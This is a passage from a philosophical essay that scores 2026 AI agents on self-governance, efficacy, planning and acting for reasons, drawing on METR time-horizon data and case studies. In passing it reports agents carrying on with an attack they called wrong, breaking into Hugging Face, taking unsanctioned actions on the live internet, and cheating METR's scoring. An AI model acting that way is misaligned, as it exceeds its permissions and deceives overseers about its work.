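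Typical sessions are much shorter than Codex's 25 hours. In data that Anthropic gathered from Claude Code when Claude Opus 4.5 was a current model, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, and the median turn was far shorter. A turn is the time the agent works before it stops or the user interrupts. These data are weak evidence of how long an agent could keep working, because they predate the change to auto mode and a short turn may only mean that the job was small.

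### Governing oneself

None of these numbers directly measures self-governance. For example, a hospital program might copy patient records to a second building every night for six years without anyone checking on it, switching to another disk when one fails. A trainee surgeon at the same hospital may not make an incision until a consultant has approved it, and the consultant watches her throughout. The program has far more operational autonomy than she does. But she can ask whether the patient really wants the operation, decide that he doesn't, and refuse to take part. She could also conclude that surgery is the wrong career for her. The program can't consider whether the records ought to be copied, however long it runs unsupervised.

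Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of self-governance begins with desires about desires. A man may want a cigarette and also want not to act on that desire. Frankfurt thought that a person acts freely when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. He called a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on a "wanton", and he thought that a wanton could be very good at working out how to get what it wants. If he is right, neither skill at planning nor long unsupervised work is evidence of self-governance. A wanton could even reach level A.5 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, since their levels don't depend on human-like mental states.

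Kant's requirement is stricter. A rational being governs itself when the principles it acts on get their authority from its own reason. Someone who avoids lying only to protect his reputation doesn't meet this requirement, because he would have no reason to follow the rule if he stopped caring what people thought. To govern himself, he would have to ask whether he could will that everyone act on his principle, and keep to it for that reason. Making up a personal rule isn't enough, since a burglar could make it a rule to steal only on Tuesdays. Running unaided isn't enough either. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant remarked that a turnspit, a device for roasting meat, also moves by itself once somebody has wound it up.

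Formosa and colleagues draw on both traditions and later work to describe a spectrum of autonomy. It starts with "machine autonomy", a computer's ability to follow a complex algorithm in response to its surroundings without human input at the time. A self-driving car has this, unlike a remote-controlled one. The spectrum ends with the full autonomy of some mature humans, which requires authenticity and competence. Authenticity means that the agent's values are its own and not the product of manipulation or oppression. Competence includes the ability to reflect critically on one's values and adopt ends as a result, as well as attitudes such as self-respect and self-trust.

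They also require a genuine choice between worthwhile options. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz, a man stuck in a pit can choose whether to drink a drop of water now or later, but he is hardly directing his life.

Formosa and colleagues conclude that current AI systems lack all of this and belong near the machine end. Some of their reasons are stronger than others. As they point out, a language model can write "I respect myself" without having any self-respect, so its statements about its own attitudes are weak evidence. But a modest degree of self-governance may not require self-respect. A severely depressed woman may have almost none and still be able to question how she lives. Raz's pit also seems a poor model for an agent with a computer, a budget and two weeks to work, although Formosa and colleagues would answer that such a system weighs its many options against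 criteria it did not endorse. Their most serious objection is that AI systems can't revise their basic values, and the evidence on that needs a closer look.

### Whether trained values could supply some of it

Formosa and colleagues treat autonomy as a spectrum, so on their view a system could have a little of it. A defender of AI agents might argue that training has already given them that much. When a model refuses a harmful request, its trained disposition to avoid harm overrides its disposition to be helpful, somewhat as the smoker's wish to quit might override his craving.

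The comparison between a model that refuses a request and Frankfurt's smoker is incomplete. The smoker has an attitude *towards* his craving, whereas the model may only have two dispositions of different strengths. A lift also has priorities, because its rule against closing the doors on a passenger overrides its rule for moving to the next floor, but nobody thinks the lift endorses the safety rule. Gary Watson raised a similar difficulty about people in 1975. If a second-order desire is just one more desire, it is unclear why it should represent the person's own view any more than other desires do.

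A weaker objection is that the values came from training. Parents teach a boy not to lie long before he can assess the rule. At twenty he may think it over, decide that it is right apart from a few exceptions, and keep to it because he agrees with it. The rule is then his own, and it would be strange to say that he can govern himself only by values nobody taught him. An upbringing threatens self-governance when it also takes away the ability to question what it teaches. The woman raised to serve her husband may endorse that value wholeheartedly, which would satisfy Frankfurt. Critics of his view deny that she is autonomous, and one good reason to doubt it is that she would have endorsed the value whatever she had learned about her situation.

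For AI, this means trained values could support some self-governance if the system could also criticise them and change its conduct as a result. Models can criticise a principle when someone asks them to. But that criticism may not be real reflection on their reasons, and the evidence that it governs what they do is poor. For example, the July agents noted that the attack was wrong but mostly carried on with it.

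A single failure by one unreleased model doesn't prove that AI agents are incapable of governing themselves. In Stanley Milgram's best-known obedience experiment in the 1960s, 26 of 40 participants kept giving what they believed were electric shocks up to the highest level, many of them in obvious distress. We don't conclude that these people were incapable of governing themselves, because people show that ability elsewhere in their lives, such as when they leave a religion or give up eating meat. There is much less evidence of this kind for AI agents.

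Memory gives agents one limited way to revise how they work. An agent that can write to its own files can record a new rule, which its later sessions will read. Carlini's agents revised their methods this way, using notes about approaches that had failed. An agent could in principle also record a revised *value*, but its trained dispositions would stay the same, and the next session might ignore the note. People also break their resolutions, but with practice they can eventually change the underlying habit.

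Agents may also develop little self-governance partly by design. Developers who value control have good reason to build agents that work alone for days but change their goals only when told to. Menon and colleagues found that several models switched from maximising profits to cutting emissions as soon as their standing instruction changed. Companies want this from an assistant, but on Kant's view it is the reverse of self-legislation, because the new principle's authority came entirely from whoever wrote the instruction.

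### Scores for each sense

The scores below apply to the AI agents of 2026, and they vary more with the set-up than those for goal-directedness do.

| Sense of autonomy | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels | A.3 in general, A.4 for some well-defined projects | agents do most of the work, but people often step in on long tasks |
| Knight Institute levels | mostly third or fourth, fifth in some set-ups | the developer or user can choose the level, and software is taking over many approvals |
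| Dung's minimal autonomy | met by agents in continuous loops, not by chatbots that wait | such agents choose what to do next without a new request |
| Dung's high autonomy | moderate | agents can form unintended goals, but seldom keep what they learn |
| Self-governance | low | models can criticise a principle, but there is little evidence that this changes their conduct |

The low score for self-governance is the least certain, because researchers have mostly tested whether agents keep to their goals, not whether they can revise them well. A direct test would give an agent a principle and then present it with good and bad arguments against it. A self-governing agent would revise the principle only in response to the good ones. It would then apply the revised principle to new cases in later sessions, even when this made its task harder and nobody had reminded it.

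## How far can current agents change the world without human help?

Efficacy is an agent's power to affect the world without going through somebody else. A high autonomy score is little evidence of efficacy, because an agent can work alone for days and change only a folder of files.

### In the loop, on the loop or absent

Dung grades efficacy by the part a human plays. A system has no efficacy if a human is "in the loop", meaning the system only presents information and a person acts on it. It has low efficacy if it controls a physical or virtual environment itself while a human "on the loop" supervises, corrects and helps it. It has high efficacy if it can act directly and successfully on the physical world to achieve its goals, with no human assisting or monitoring it.

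That is why plain language models have no efficacy. When a chatbot suggests a bread recipe, a person still has to bake the bread. Animals score high because they change their physical surroundings without help.

The test combines whether a person is involved with whether the environment is physical, but one doesn't determine the other. For example, a program that moves real money between bank accounts without supervision seems to be above the low level, but it doesn't reach the high level because it doesn't act on physical objects.

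It is also doubtful that monitoring alone should lower the efficacy score. A trainee surgeon changes the patient's body just as much when a consultant watches her operate as when she operates alone. The consultant reduces what she can do only by stopping her or taking over. Who carries out the action matters more for efficacy than whether someone is watching, and monitoring fits better under autonomy, where the supervision levels already cover it.

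### Impact and environment

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel base their efficacy levels on an agent's impact and its environment, and they distinguish four degrees of impact. An agent limited to observation can't change anything. A constrained agent has small, local and usually temporary effects, while an intermediate one can make substantial and lasting changes. A comprehensive agent has nearly full control.

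One proposal is to measure an agent's impact by "empowerment", a number from 0 to 1 for how far its actions can influence what it later perceives. An agent scoring below 0.33 would count as constrained, and one scoring 0.67 or more as comprehensive. This measure misses effects the agent never observes. For example, an agent that emailed a false rumour to a million people and never saw the replies could do a lot of harm with little empowerment.

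Environments can be simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment is a closed space, such as a game, that people can often reset. In a mediated environment, the agent influences the real world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment, the agent handles tangible objects without human help, and nobody can simply reset the results. Combining impact and environment gives a level from E.0 to E.5.

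| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Observation only | E.0 | E.0 | E.0 |

Above the bottom row, each step up or to the right adds one level. An agent with complete control of a simulation therefore gets the same level, E.3, as a robot that can make only small changes to a real room, which is hard to accept if the levels are meant to indicate risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the matrix only as initial guidance. They say the weight given to each environment may need adjusting, and that further dimensions such as speed, scale and reversibility could improve the matrix.

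### A coding agent on the live internet

Suppose an online shop gives a coding agent internet access and the password to its website. The agent notices that the checkout page charges the wrong tax, corrects the code and publishes the new version. From then on, every customer pays the corrected tax, although no employee approved or made the change.

None of the three environments fits this case. The shop is not a simulation, because the customers and their money are real. It isn't a mediated environment, because the agent didn't need a person to act on its output. It doesn't seem to be a physical environment either, because the agent moved no tangible object. If we call the impact intermediate, the agent could get E.2, E.3 or E.4, depending on which environment we choose.

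Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet at E.3, the level for intermediate impact in a mediated environment. They describe the model as acting mainly through a mediated environment, but able to affect the world "more directly" through API calls, which are requests that one program sends to another. But an API call that needs no human falls outside their definition of "mediated", as does one of their examples of high impact, a financial system that executes trades worth millions.

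It would be better to add a fourth environment for live digital systems, where an agent acts directly on real accounts, websites and records. If deleting a database counted as changing a physical object because computers are physical, AlphaGo would also belong in the physical column, since Go programs run on hardware too.

The level for this environment should depend on how much harm the agent's changes could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank physical environments highest because changes there persist and may be irreversible. The same is often true of live digital systems. An agent that wiped a hospital's only copy of its patient records would do far more harm than a robot that broke a cup. For the shop, a level between E.3 and E.4 seems reasonable. If the same agent ran a power grid, it could reach E.5 without a body, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include controllers of critical infrastructure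 at that level.

The abstract of the *Nature* version doesn't settle whether live digital systems now have a place among the environments.

### What agents have done on computers

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising and up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. Each piece of code was written by one copy and checked for faults by at least two others.

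Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do this by hand. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in making the result look impressive. But outsiders can check some of his account. He reports that Claude Code has run on the new version since June, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his own copy of Claude Code.

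For most of the project, Sumner was on the loop. He read what the agents produced, and when something went wrong, he usually had Claude change the process instead of correcting the code himself. Early on, the agents interfered with one another by running commands that set aside or discarded unfinished changes, so he had Claude add a rule against those commands. Telling the agents to be careful was not enough for some of the heavier tests, so he also had the operating system limit memory and processor use.

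At the end, he made sure that the tests were really running, tried out the program and merged the new code into Bun. The agents had rewritten the code directly, but their work could reach users only if he approved it. By Dung's test, they had low efficacy within the project and none beyond it, even though reviewing and merging the code took far less work than writing it.

Other agents have reached outsiders without anyone's approval. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. These agents carried out their actions themselves, so in this respect they had more efficacy than the agents that rewrote Bun, although they achieved much less.

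### What robots can do

A robot's actions can qualify for the physical column, but robots still need a lot of help with most jobs. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) assesses robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because they follow a script or a remote operator. The robots it covers are best at navigation, and they already deliver food in several cities, carry goods through warehouses and inspect infrastructure in remote places.

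Handling objects is much harder. Robots can reliably pick thousands of kinds of item in a warehouse, because the task is simple and the company can design the building around the robots. Amazon's Vulcan arm does this at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. In the demonstration that Epoch AI found closest to furniture assembly, the robot only positioned planks, and a human drove all the screws. Epoch AI identifies the main bottleneck as transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining.

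Some manufacturers' figures sound better than this, but a success rate doesn't show how often a person stepped in. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* (2026), for example, reports that a robot called G2 worked for 140 continuous hours on an electronics production line with a 99.9% success rate. Shimel's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026) suggests a more useful standard: whether customers repeatedly pay robots to do useful work "without a human quietly standing behind the curtain".

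Many robots already at work are purpose-built systems, not language-model agents. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested whether a coding agent can control a robot. Eight researchers with no robotics expertise tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls, and the team that could use Claude took about half as long as the team that couldn't.

Anthropic later had Claude Opus 4.7 do the programming itself. Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams* reports that the model finished some of the tasks about 20 times faster than the quickest human team. Anthropic described this as working without human help, but a researcher still connected the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands, which counts as having a human on the loop under Dung's test.

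Claude also failed at the last task, which was to make the robot dog fetch the ball autonomously. It moved the robot behind the ball but couldn't control it well enough to knock the ball back to the start. Anthropic thinks that current models could very likely do this with more time and scaffolding.

### Permissions

The online shop's agent could score very differently with the same model, depending on what the shop allows. The table shows its level in each case, assuming that its impact is always intermediate.

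| What the shop allows | Dung's test | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix |
|---|---|---|
| suggesting changes for staff to make | none | E.3 |
| editing a private test copy of the website | low | E.2 |
| changing the live website while an engineer supervises | low | no clear place, perhaps E.3 to E.4 |
| changing the live website unsupervised | no clear place, above low | no clear place, perhaps E.3 to E.4 |
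| directing warehouse robots unsupervised | high, if it succeeds | E.4 |

An administrator could move the agent from the second row to the fourth by changing a few settings. The agents that rewrote Bun would have scored higher if Sumner had let them merge and release the code themselves. Restricting permissions can also lower a score. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in its tests but is now adding tighter network controls, so the same models will be able to affect less in those tests.

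An agent needs the ability to act as well as permission. Claude was connected to the robot dog but still couldn't fetch the ball. Ability is still the main limit on most physical tasks. On computers, where agents can now rewrite a program as large as Bun, the people who control their access increasingly determine what they may do. A better model with no access would still have no efficacy.

Access also depends on the model, since a skilled agent may gain access that nobody meant to give it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could reach far more than OpenAI had intended. Anyone scoring efficacy should therefore find out what a system can reach, not just what its permissions allow.

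This makes efficacy an odd feature to attribute to an agent. A cat always has its claws, but a coding agent can lose most of its efficacy when somebody changes a password. We wouldn't normally call a surgeon less of an agent when her hospital pass expires, because she has the same skills and judgement but fewer opportunities to use them. Chai and Railton define an agent by its internal architecture, and efficacy is not among their seven capacities. On their view, a coding agent that loses its access would be the same agent in a less powerful position.

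Dung could reply that the score applies to the whole assembly, so removing a tool creates a different system with a different profile. That works for a tool or a robot arm but less well for a password, because the website's owner can change who may log in without touching the agent. Efficacy is better understood as a relation between a system and the place where it works, so a score should come with a date and a description of what the system could access at the time.

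This is no drawback for a regulator, because the harm an agent could do also depends on where people use it. It matters more when we ask whether a system can act rightly or wrongly. A toddler with the keys to a car can do far more damage than he could without them, but he is no more responsible for it.

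## What do task-horizon measurements show about an agent's planning?

The most quoted measure of what agents can manage over a long job is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's estimates have risen from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to many hours for the models of 2026. These estimates don't directly measure how far ahead agents can plan, because a task can take a long time without needing much of a plan, and some short tasks need a very good one.

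### What counts as planning

On Dung's scale, planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicting far ahead. It also requires a learned sensitivity to instrumental value, a condition from Butlin. This excludes a weather program that predicts next week's rain but makes no decisions. A woman who buys flour on Friday to bake a cake on Sunday shows this sensitivity, because she has no use for the flour on Friday.

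Dung thinks planning requires some flexibility, so he would not count a young squirrel burying nuts before its first winter as planning if evolution has hard-wired the behaviour. He expects at least minimal planning in all mammals, and he credits reinforcement-learning systems with it because they learn to work for later rewards.

Language-model agents very probably have it too. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that training models with reinforcement learning for long sequences of actions may explain why horizons have grown faster since 2024. Agents' behaviour also fits Dung's description. A coding agent hunting for a bug may add a line that prints the value of a variable, read the result and then delete the line, which has no use in the finished program and was added only to get that information. Together with the evidence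 that a model can choose a rhyme before writing the words that lead to it, this supports at least a minimal score. Higher scores on Dung's dimension depend on how far ahead an agent can plan, which is much harder to establish.

### Levels of goal complexity

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat planning as part of goal complexity. They compare a complex goal to a maze, which is harder if it is bigger, has more choices at each junction or requires the agent to reach several places in a certain order.

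| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| GC.0, none | pursues no goal, so it isn't an agent |
| GC.1, minimal | pursues a single goal fairly directly |
| GC.2, low | pursues a single goal through a more complex sequence of actions |
| GC.3, intermediate | breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly |
| GC.4, high | balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard to achieve |
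| GC.5, unbounded | does all of this, generates its own goal structures without limit and interprets vague objectives |

They suggest using the length of the plans a task requires as a proxy for complexity, with typical human effort as the baseline, and cite METR's work on time horizons. This proxy captures only part of what they mean by complexity, which also includes trade-offs. For example, a drone may have to search as much ground as possible while saving energy and avoiding hazards, and this trade-off could be very hard even in a two-minute flight.

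The time horizon can also grow greatly without changing the level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at GC.4, and Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons of 18 and 29 minutes for the two versions of that model. A model with a 16-hour horizon can do tasks more than 30 times as long, but the scale has only one higher level, GC.5, which requires an agent to generate goals and make sense of vague ones. An agent might never do that, however long its tasks became.

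### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program that scores each result. One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. Working out from examples how to convert a data file from one format to another takes about an hour, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes about eight hours.

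METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. An agent then attempts each task several times, about eight in the original study, and METR counts each run as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

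success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The success rate follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve when plotted against the logarithm of t. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 80%.

For example, METR (2026) lists a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on its original set of tasks. These two points determine the curve. For the success rate to be 80% at 27 minutes, (27 ÷ 289)^β must equal 0.25, so β is about 0.58. For a 16-hour (960-minute) task, (960 ÷ 289)^0.58 is about 2, so the expected success rate is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or about 33%.

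GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, less than half that of Claude Opus 4.5. But the two models' 80% horizons were almost the same, with GPT-5's at 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. If horizons measured planning, the models would be about equally good planners at an 80% success rate but very different at 50%. The estimates are also imprecise. METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to about 21 hours.

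An agent's horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so Codex's 25-hour run doesn't give it a 25-hour horizon. The success rate at a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Something other than task length must account for much of that difference.

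### The latest figures

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The set that METR introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

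Cheating makes long horizons even harder to measure. METR checks for runs in which an agent exploits the scoring method instead of doing the task properly, and human reviewers decide whether to change the result. In June, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. None of these figures reliably measures planning. An agent that cheats may have planned how to do it, but the time a human needs for the original task doesn't measure how difficult the cheating was.

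METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The resulting update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend.

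The agents did worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

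Designing a test is arguably closer to planning than most coding is, because the designer has to think ahead to what researchers will learn from it, whereas a coding agent can often run its program and fix whatever goes wrong. But the poor results don't prove that the agents failed to plan. They may have planned competently but had a poor sense of what was interesting, and so designed tests that nobody needed.

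Real research may be even harder. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to score the answers. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts based on the chart, but it is weaker evidence about planning, because real work also involves unclear instructions, unfamiliar code and other people.

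### What makes long tasks hard

If planning were the main obstacle on long tasks, we would expect bad plans to cause many failures. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 31 failed runs by an agent using GPT-4 and 32 by an agent using o1, a later OpenAI model, and assigned each failure to one category.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Incorrect mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
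| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Only 10 of the 63 failures were due to poor planning or choice of tools. The clearest improvement was in recovering from errors. GPT-4 often tried the same thing over and over, which o1 rarely did. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. The models are old, the samples are small, and o1's failures came on harder tasks. The low count of planning and tool-choice failures could mean that the agents planned well or that the tasks seldom required planning.

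The design of the tasks suggests that many required little foresight. Kwa and colleagues note that very few penalize single mistakes. The environment usually stays the same unless the agent changes it, no other agents compete with it, and it rarely has to ration a limited resource. Under these conditions, an agent can often use trial and error instead of foresight.

Agents had more trouble when trying things out carried a penalty. In two tasks, they had to work out a hidden function and were penalized for each attempt to get information about it. These were among the hardest tasks for their length. The agents may have been bad at planning which questions to ask, but they may also have been bad at mathematics or at judging whether an answer was right.

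Reliability alone can produce a long horizon. Suppose an agent had the same small chance of ruining its work in each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a human would take. Its success rate would then have a half-life, halving each time task length increased by a fixed amount. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises this possibility. If developers halved the agent's error rate, its 50% horizon would double, even if it planned no further ahead than before.

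This simple model doesn't fit the data exactly. It implies the 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it was 4 to 6 times as long. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. Still, the model shows that an agent's horizon can rise without its planning getting better.

### Human time and the depth of a plan

The time a person takes is also a poor measure of how much planning a task needs. Kwa and colleagues gave some real software jobs from METR's own work to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. Writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The plan was equally simple for both, but the contractor didn't know the code. The models tested never completed this job in 30 attempts, though they completed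 some others that took the maintainers just as long.

Human time can be a poor predictor of difficulty even on METR's own tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 of these tasks. Longer tasks were harder for the models overall, but those that took people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two increases look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian warn that there may also be ranges of longer tasks in which difficulty barely changes with length.

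They also estimated each model's overall ability at the tasks without converting it into human time. Once rescaled, these estimates were almost identical to the horizons on METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability at software tasks, of which planning is only one part.

Differences between domains also suggest that time horizons do not mainly measure a general ability to plan. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, because AI abilities vary greatly between types of task. METR now expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. This variation could also arise because planning depends on knowing the subject, as when a chess master plans well in chess but badly in cooking. In that case, though, a software horizon would tell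 us little about how well the same agent would plan other work.

The best argument for treating a horizon as evidence of planning is that METR's long tasks are meant to consist of connected steps. METR explains that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

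Such a task clearly requires decisions that depend on one another, which is the first part of Dung's definition. But a programmer can often debug a system by remembering what she has tried and responding sensibly to each new fault, without foreseeing later ones. A long horizon is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent can keep its decisions connected over a long task, but much weaker evidence that it chooses its early steps with the later ones in mind.

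### A test of foresight

To isolate planning, testers would have to vary how much foresight a task needs while keeping its length and required knowledge the same. Suppose an agent has to build a booking system for a hotel and can't change the database design after choosing it. In one version of the task, the instructions say that the last step will be a report on each guest. In the other version, it will be a report on each room. Each report requires a different database design, but both versions take a person the same amount of time.

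An agent that plans ahead would choose the database design that suits the final report in each version of the task. An agent that handled each step only as it arrived would probably choose the same design for both versions and fail one of them. Like outcome devaluation, the test changes something about the future and checks whether the agent acts differently now. Testers could then let the agent redesign the database halfway through. If its success rate rose sharply, it had probably been relying on trial and error.

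They would also have to find out how much of the planning came from the scaffold. For o1, Kwa and colleagues used a scaffold called Triframe. At each step, it had the model write a plan, propose three actions based on the plan and three that ignored it, and score all six twice. The scaffold then carried out the action with the highest average score. Because the scaffold made the model plan and compare alternatives, the model might plan much less without it.

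### Puzzles without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark, comes closer to testing foresight than METR's tasks do. The Japanese technology site ASCII.jp's report *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* describes it as a set of game-like tasks in unfamiliar environments. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the agent has to explore, work them out and plan how to win. The benchmark also compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number people need, so relying on blind trial and error puts an agent at a disadvantage.

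GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness, or scaffold, adapted for OpenAI's models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did. But it scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness. According to ASCII.jp, the adapted harness preserves the model's reasoning state. This could help with planning, because an agent that loses its earlier reasoning may have to plan again, but it could equally help the agent remember the rules it has discovered.

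The high score is good evidence that an agent can choose actions efficiently in an environment it has never seen. It is less clear how much of the success came from planning, because an agent that worked out the rules faster would also need fewer actions. Live Science adds that the puzzles are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A plan for such a puzzle doesn't have to allow for chance or for other people changing their minds.

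### Where current agents fall

On the scale of low, moderate and high, the best AI agents of 2026 merit a moderate score for Dung's planning dimension. They exceed the minimal level because they can coordinate many decisions over long software tasks and solve unfamiliar puzzles efficiently. A high score would need better evidence that they choose early steps for the sake of much later ones without a person or a scaffold organising the work.

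GC.4 is the best fit among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, at least for software. The agents that built Carlini's compiler had to complete many difficult subgoals, although his tests helped them decide what to work on. The failure to design useful tests for METR is a reason to withhold GC.5, which requires an agent to turn a vague objective into a sensible goal. Longer horizons on well-specified tasks would not change that, because the people who write those tasks have already set the goal.

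## Do current agents act for reasons?

A man may give money to a hospital because the patients need help or because he wants his name on a wall, and the donation looks the same either way. For Davidson, the reason for which someone acts is the one that actually caused him to act, not just one he could truthfully cite. The donor may know that the patients need help and still have given the money to get his name on the wall.

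Of Dung's five dimensions of agency, intentionality, or the capacity to act for reasons, is the closest to traditional accounts of action and the hardest to score. A log may show how long an agent worked and which files it changed, but not which considerations led it to act or whether they were reasons *for the agent*.

### Butlin's standard and Dung's

Butlin sets the lower standard, which he applies to model-based reinforcement learners. For example, a delivery robot of this kind might turn left because it represents that the left corridor leads to the kitchen and that reaching the kitchen earns a reward. For Butlin, the fact about the corridor is the robot's reason because it counts in favour of turning left, given the robot's goal.

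Dung treats this as mere goal-directed control, and also worries that such a low standard would count too much as acting for reasons. When a woman reaches for a cup, her brain calculates how far to bend her elbow, using representations she can neither experience nor reflect on. The calculation responds to where the cup is, but she didn't choose the exact angle of her elbow for a reason.

His own standard has two parts, beliefs and reflection. For beliefs he uses an account that Newen and Starzak developed for animals. Suppose a cook believes that her oven runs hot. On this account, three things make that a belief:

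- It is recombinable. She can join it to other information and use it for different ends, such as baking bread, warning a colleague or burning a rival's pie.
- It has structure, with one element that stands for the oven and another for the property of running hot.
- It responds to evidence. She can take in new information, connect it to the same oven and change her mind if a thermometer shows a normal temperature.

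To reflect, the cook must also be able to recognise revenge as her reason for burning the pie, ask whether it is a good reason, and drop the plan if she decides it isn't.

### Beliefs

Current agents do fairly well on the first part. A coding agent that finds a server set to the wrong time zone can use that fact to repair a fault, explain a customer's complaint or reschedule a backup. Researchers have also found some evidence of structure inside the models, such as a rough map of walls and open squares recovered from GPT-OSS-20B.

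*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives indirect evidence that models respond to new information, although it was designed to study something else. It gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, first without hints and then with various hints towards a wrong answer. In about 6,000 attempts, a hint that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong answer moved the models to that answer 2,034 times, compared with only 186 times when the wrong answer was put at the top of the list. The models were broadly right to respond more to the professor's opinion, because expert opinion is evidence and list position isn't, even if they gave it too much weight.

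This is weaker than a direct test of belief revision, which would give a model evidence of varying strength against something it had accepted, then check whether its later decisions on related matters changed to fit. Agents might do badly at adjusting those later decisions, as the model that put the phone in a drawer did when its task changed.

Current agents also have limited memory, but that is a poor reason to deny that they believe anything during a task. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares a language model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, to show how much the model lacks. Leonard cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. But he clearly has beliefs, though he soon forgets the new ones.

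### Stated reasons and real influences

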